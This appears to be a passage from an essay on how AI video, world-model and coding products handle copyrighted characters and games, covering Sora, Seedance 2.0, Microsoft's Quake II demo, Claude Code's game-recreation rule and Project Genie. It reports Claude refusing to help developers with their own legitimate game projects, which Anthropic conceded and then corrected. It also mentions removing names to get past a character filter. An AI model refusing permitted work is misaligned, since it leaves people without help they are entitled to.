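Copyright may have played some part in Sora's closure, but OpenAI gave other reasons. Sora used a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). This is believable because Altman had complained in October that people were making far more videos than expected, many for tiny audiences, and that OpenAI would "have to somehow make money". So the closure is poor evidence that opt-in failed. The Sora researchers moved to simulating worlds for robotics, which is close to what Google DeepMind does with Genie, but without a public app where people can request characters such as Mario.

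The collapse also makes the deal weaker evidence of what a character is worth. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI was going to pay entirely in stock warrants, which are rights to buy its shares later. It would be hard to derive a price for one character from that.

### ByteDance and Seedance 2.0

ByteDance went through something similar in February 2026. Soon after it released its video generator Seedance 2.0, users posted clips of characters such as Spider-Man and Darth Vader, and Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter within days. On 16 February ByteDance said that it respected intellectual property and was strengthening its safeguards. This evidently did not reassure the studios, because the Motion Picture Association sent its own letter four days later.

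The association had responded to Sora 2 with a public statement rather than a letter of this kind, possibly because Altman had already offered rights holders a specific choice to take part or stay out. ByteDance promised better safeguards without saying what they would block.

### Microsoft and *Quake II*

Microsoft avoided the dispute by using a game it owns. In 2025 it put an AI-generated version of the shooting game *Quake II* (1997) on its website to demonstrate Muse, its AI model for video games. Like Project Genie, Muse generates each frame in response to the player's actions. Microsoft has owned the game's developer, id Software, since 2021, so it didn't need anyone else's permission to show the game's monsters.

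Microsoft owns *Quake II*, but its demo of the game was still unpopular. The company said it did "not intend for this to fully replicate" playing the original, and many social media users were scathing, according to Video Games Chronicle. One complained that the demo needed the same equipment as the real game and a billion times more electricity. The number is exaggerated, but the complaint is reasonable, since anyone who wants to play *Quake II* can buy it.

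The approach also suits only a narrow product. Microsoft trained the demo's model on about a week of play by professional testers, who concentrated on a single level. Players get that level and can't create another by typing a description such as "a plumber in a castle". Google would need far more footage for an app that accepts any description, and it doesn't own a catalogue of games like Microsoft's.

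### Copying a game through code

Anthropic faced another kind of copying. In autumn 2026, people were using its Claude models to make existing games run on machines they were never sold for. *The Vibe-Coders Have Come For Nintendo, And Obviously This Won't End Well* (Parker, 2026) lists PC ports of games including *Metroid Prime*, *Super Mario Sunshine* and *Super Mario Odyssey*. Parker found fewer ports of Nintendo games than of Xbox and PlayStation games, and thought people were advertising the Nintendo ports more carefully because Nintendo sues so often.

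A game reaches the customer as machine code, which is instructions for one type of processor. Decompiling turns this code back into source code that a programmer can read and change. Recompiling then turns the source code into a program for another machine, such as a PC. *Why Anthropic Stopped Claude From Cloning Games* (Bhutia, 2026) reports that hobbyists sometimes spent years on a single game before AI coding tools shortened the work.

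In a recompiled *Super Mario 64*, Mario jumps exactly as high as he did in 1996 because the same instructions calculate the jump. Walls stop him, and the game counts his coins. Peters's Mario world had none of this, because Genie 3 imitates only how the game looks on screen. Project Genie users also need only a few words to make a world, not the copy of the game needed to make a port.

Copyright protects a program's code as well as its pictures, so a port can copy both. Nintendo could prove the copying by comparing files, without asking a jury whether a figure in a blue tunic looks enough like Link. A port can also replace a sale, since it contains the whole game and can be played for more than a minute. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that decompiling was fair use when a company had no other way to learn how to make its own games work on Sega's console, but that reasoning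 would not cover giving away a port of *Super Mario Odyssey*.

Claude can also write new code for a game that looks and plays like an old one. This copies no code, and anyone can use a game's rules, so whether the new game infringes depends mostly on how closely its artwork, characters and levels follow the original.

### Anthropic's rule and the developers it caught

Around 27 October 2026, Anthropic added a rule to Claude Code, its tool for programmers. The rule tells Claude to build original games and games in a genre, but not "a recreation of a specific existing game", even under another name. Anthropic did not announce the rule. *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* (Parreno, 2026) reports that an X user called Chasm found it and pointed out that users could not switch it off.

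Addy Osmani, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, confirmed the rule on 30 October. He said it was two sentences in the prompt for the Opus 5.5 model, and that Anthropic's policy already prohibited using Claude to infringe intellectual property. By then, some game companies had decided against public tests of their games because of AI remakes, according to *Anthropic may be cracking down on use of Claude* (Takahashi, 2026).

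Unlike a list of names or an image classifier, an instruction like this requires Claude to read the user's request and judge whether the project copies a particular game. Renaming the hero shouldn't get around it, whereas Peters got further with *Kingdom Hearts* by removing the names. But Claude's judgement can also be too strict. *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update* (Leong, 2026) reports that developers complained Claude had refused to help with their own projects, and that Osmani asked anyone affected to send him examples.

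Anthropic revised the rule about nine days after introducing it. When asked for a copy of a game, Claude would now offer to build an original one in the same genre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban*. Osmani conceded, without giving a number, that Claude had been "pushing back on game projects it should have just built".

The revision did not help a developer known as Big Kid Nation, whose free fan game *Pokémon Arena 2D* uses character pictures extracted from Pokémon games. On 11 November he posted Claude's refusal to work with the pictures. Claude had told him that "a game built from them is a game starring those characters" and suggested original fighters in the same five roles. He says he has spent up to $2,000 a month and worked 10 to 14 hours a day on a game that Nintendo won't make (Haddick, 2026, *Vibe-Coded Pokémon Fan Project Developer Is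 Outraged At AI Clampdowns*).

His complaint differs from those of developers who couldn't get help with their own games. Claude seems to have applied the rule to him as Anthropic intended, and its suggestion follows copyright law's distinction between game rules and drawings. The suggestion is also useless to him, because he and his followers want a game with Pokémon in it. Giving the game away would help his fair use argument a little, but probably not enough. He still hopes to release it in December, and Haddick expects an immediate takedown.

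A stronger objection to banning recreations of any specific game is that the ban treats an abandoned game from 1988 the same as *Super Mario Odyssey*, which Nintendo still sells. Bhutia cites an estimate that about 87% of games released before 2010 are "critically endangered", and argues that people who rebuild old games for new machines are in a sense preserving them. That argument would be hard to make for *ArkWeb*, an October release that sends Spider-Man swinging through the city from a 2015 Batman game.

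### Blocking early, blocking late or buying permission

| Product | Default at launch | Who objected | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | Characters allowed until the owner opted out | US studios, CODA | Promise of owner control after three days |
| Seedance 2.0 | Characters available in practice | Disney, Motion Picture Association | Promise of stronger safeguards within days |
| *Quake II* demo | One game, owned by Microsoft | Players, about quality | No copyright change needed |
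| Claude Code | General ban on infringement | Developers, about the later rule | Rule revised after about nine days |
| Project Genie | Some Disney characters blocked, Nintendo's allowed | No rights holder known to have complained publicly about copying | *Super Mario 64* blocked within days |

Google blocked Disney's characters before the launch and Mario around the time of it, and was later reported to be discussing licences with studios. But it has explained much less than OpenAI or Anthropic did. Altman told rights holders what they would be able to choose, and Osmani told developers which games Claude should still build. Google has not published anything similar for Project Genie, so neither Nintendo nor a subscriber can look up whether Link is allowed.

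The argument for blocking characters before launch is that copyright owners shouldn't have to watch every new AI product. Opt-out is especially hard on small copyright owners. OpenAI told the large agencies and studios what it was planning, but Barkin points out that less prominent creators may not have heard. Creators who don't know about Sora can't fill in its opt-out form. Blocking in advance doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, since Google protected Disney's characters better than Nintendo's.

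Blocking early can also stop legal uses. Copyright law doesn't require permission for a fair parody, and owners often refuse it. The publisher of "Oh, Pretty Woman" turned down the rap group 2 Live Crew, who released their mocking version anyway, and in 1994 the Supreme Court held that it could be fair use. An opt-in filter would have let the publisher block the song. Similarly, SpongeBob as a dictator might be a parody of a relentlessly cheerful character or might just borrow him for shock value. A filter that recognises SpongeBob will block both, even though a court could consider the difference.

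Waiting for complaints leaves more room for such jokes, and for fan work that owners know about and tolerate. Altman said many rights holders were "very excited" about what he called interactive fan fiction. He had an interest in saying so and named none of them, but some owners surely do welcome the attention. A company also learns from a launch what people request. But copies are already circulating by the time it acts.

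Creative Bloq suggests that companies may allow famous characters at first as a negotiating tactic, to attract attention before making deals. It notes that OpenAI's agreement with Disney came about two months after the Sora controversy. That timing is consistent with a deliberate tactic, but also with OpenAI misjudging the reaction and then looking for a way out.

Of these approaches, only licensing lets users make Elsa with Disney's permission. But it doesn't replace filters, because even with 200 licensed Disney characters, Sora would still have had to recognise and refuse Pikachu. Licensing also favours companies that can afford it, and users depend on a contract that can end before they have made anything, as Disney's did. A licence also comes with the owner's conditions. Nintendo might one day let subscribers play as Link, but it would be unlikely to approve a parody in which a homeowner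 has him arrested for smashing pots.
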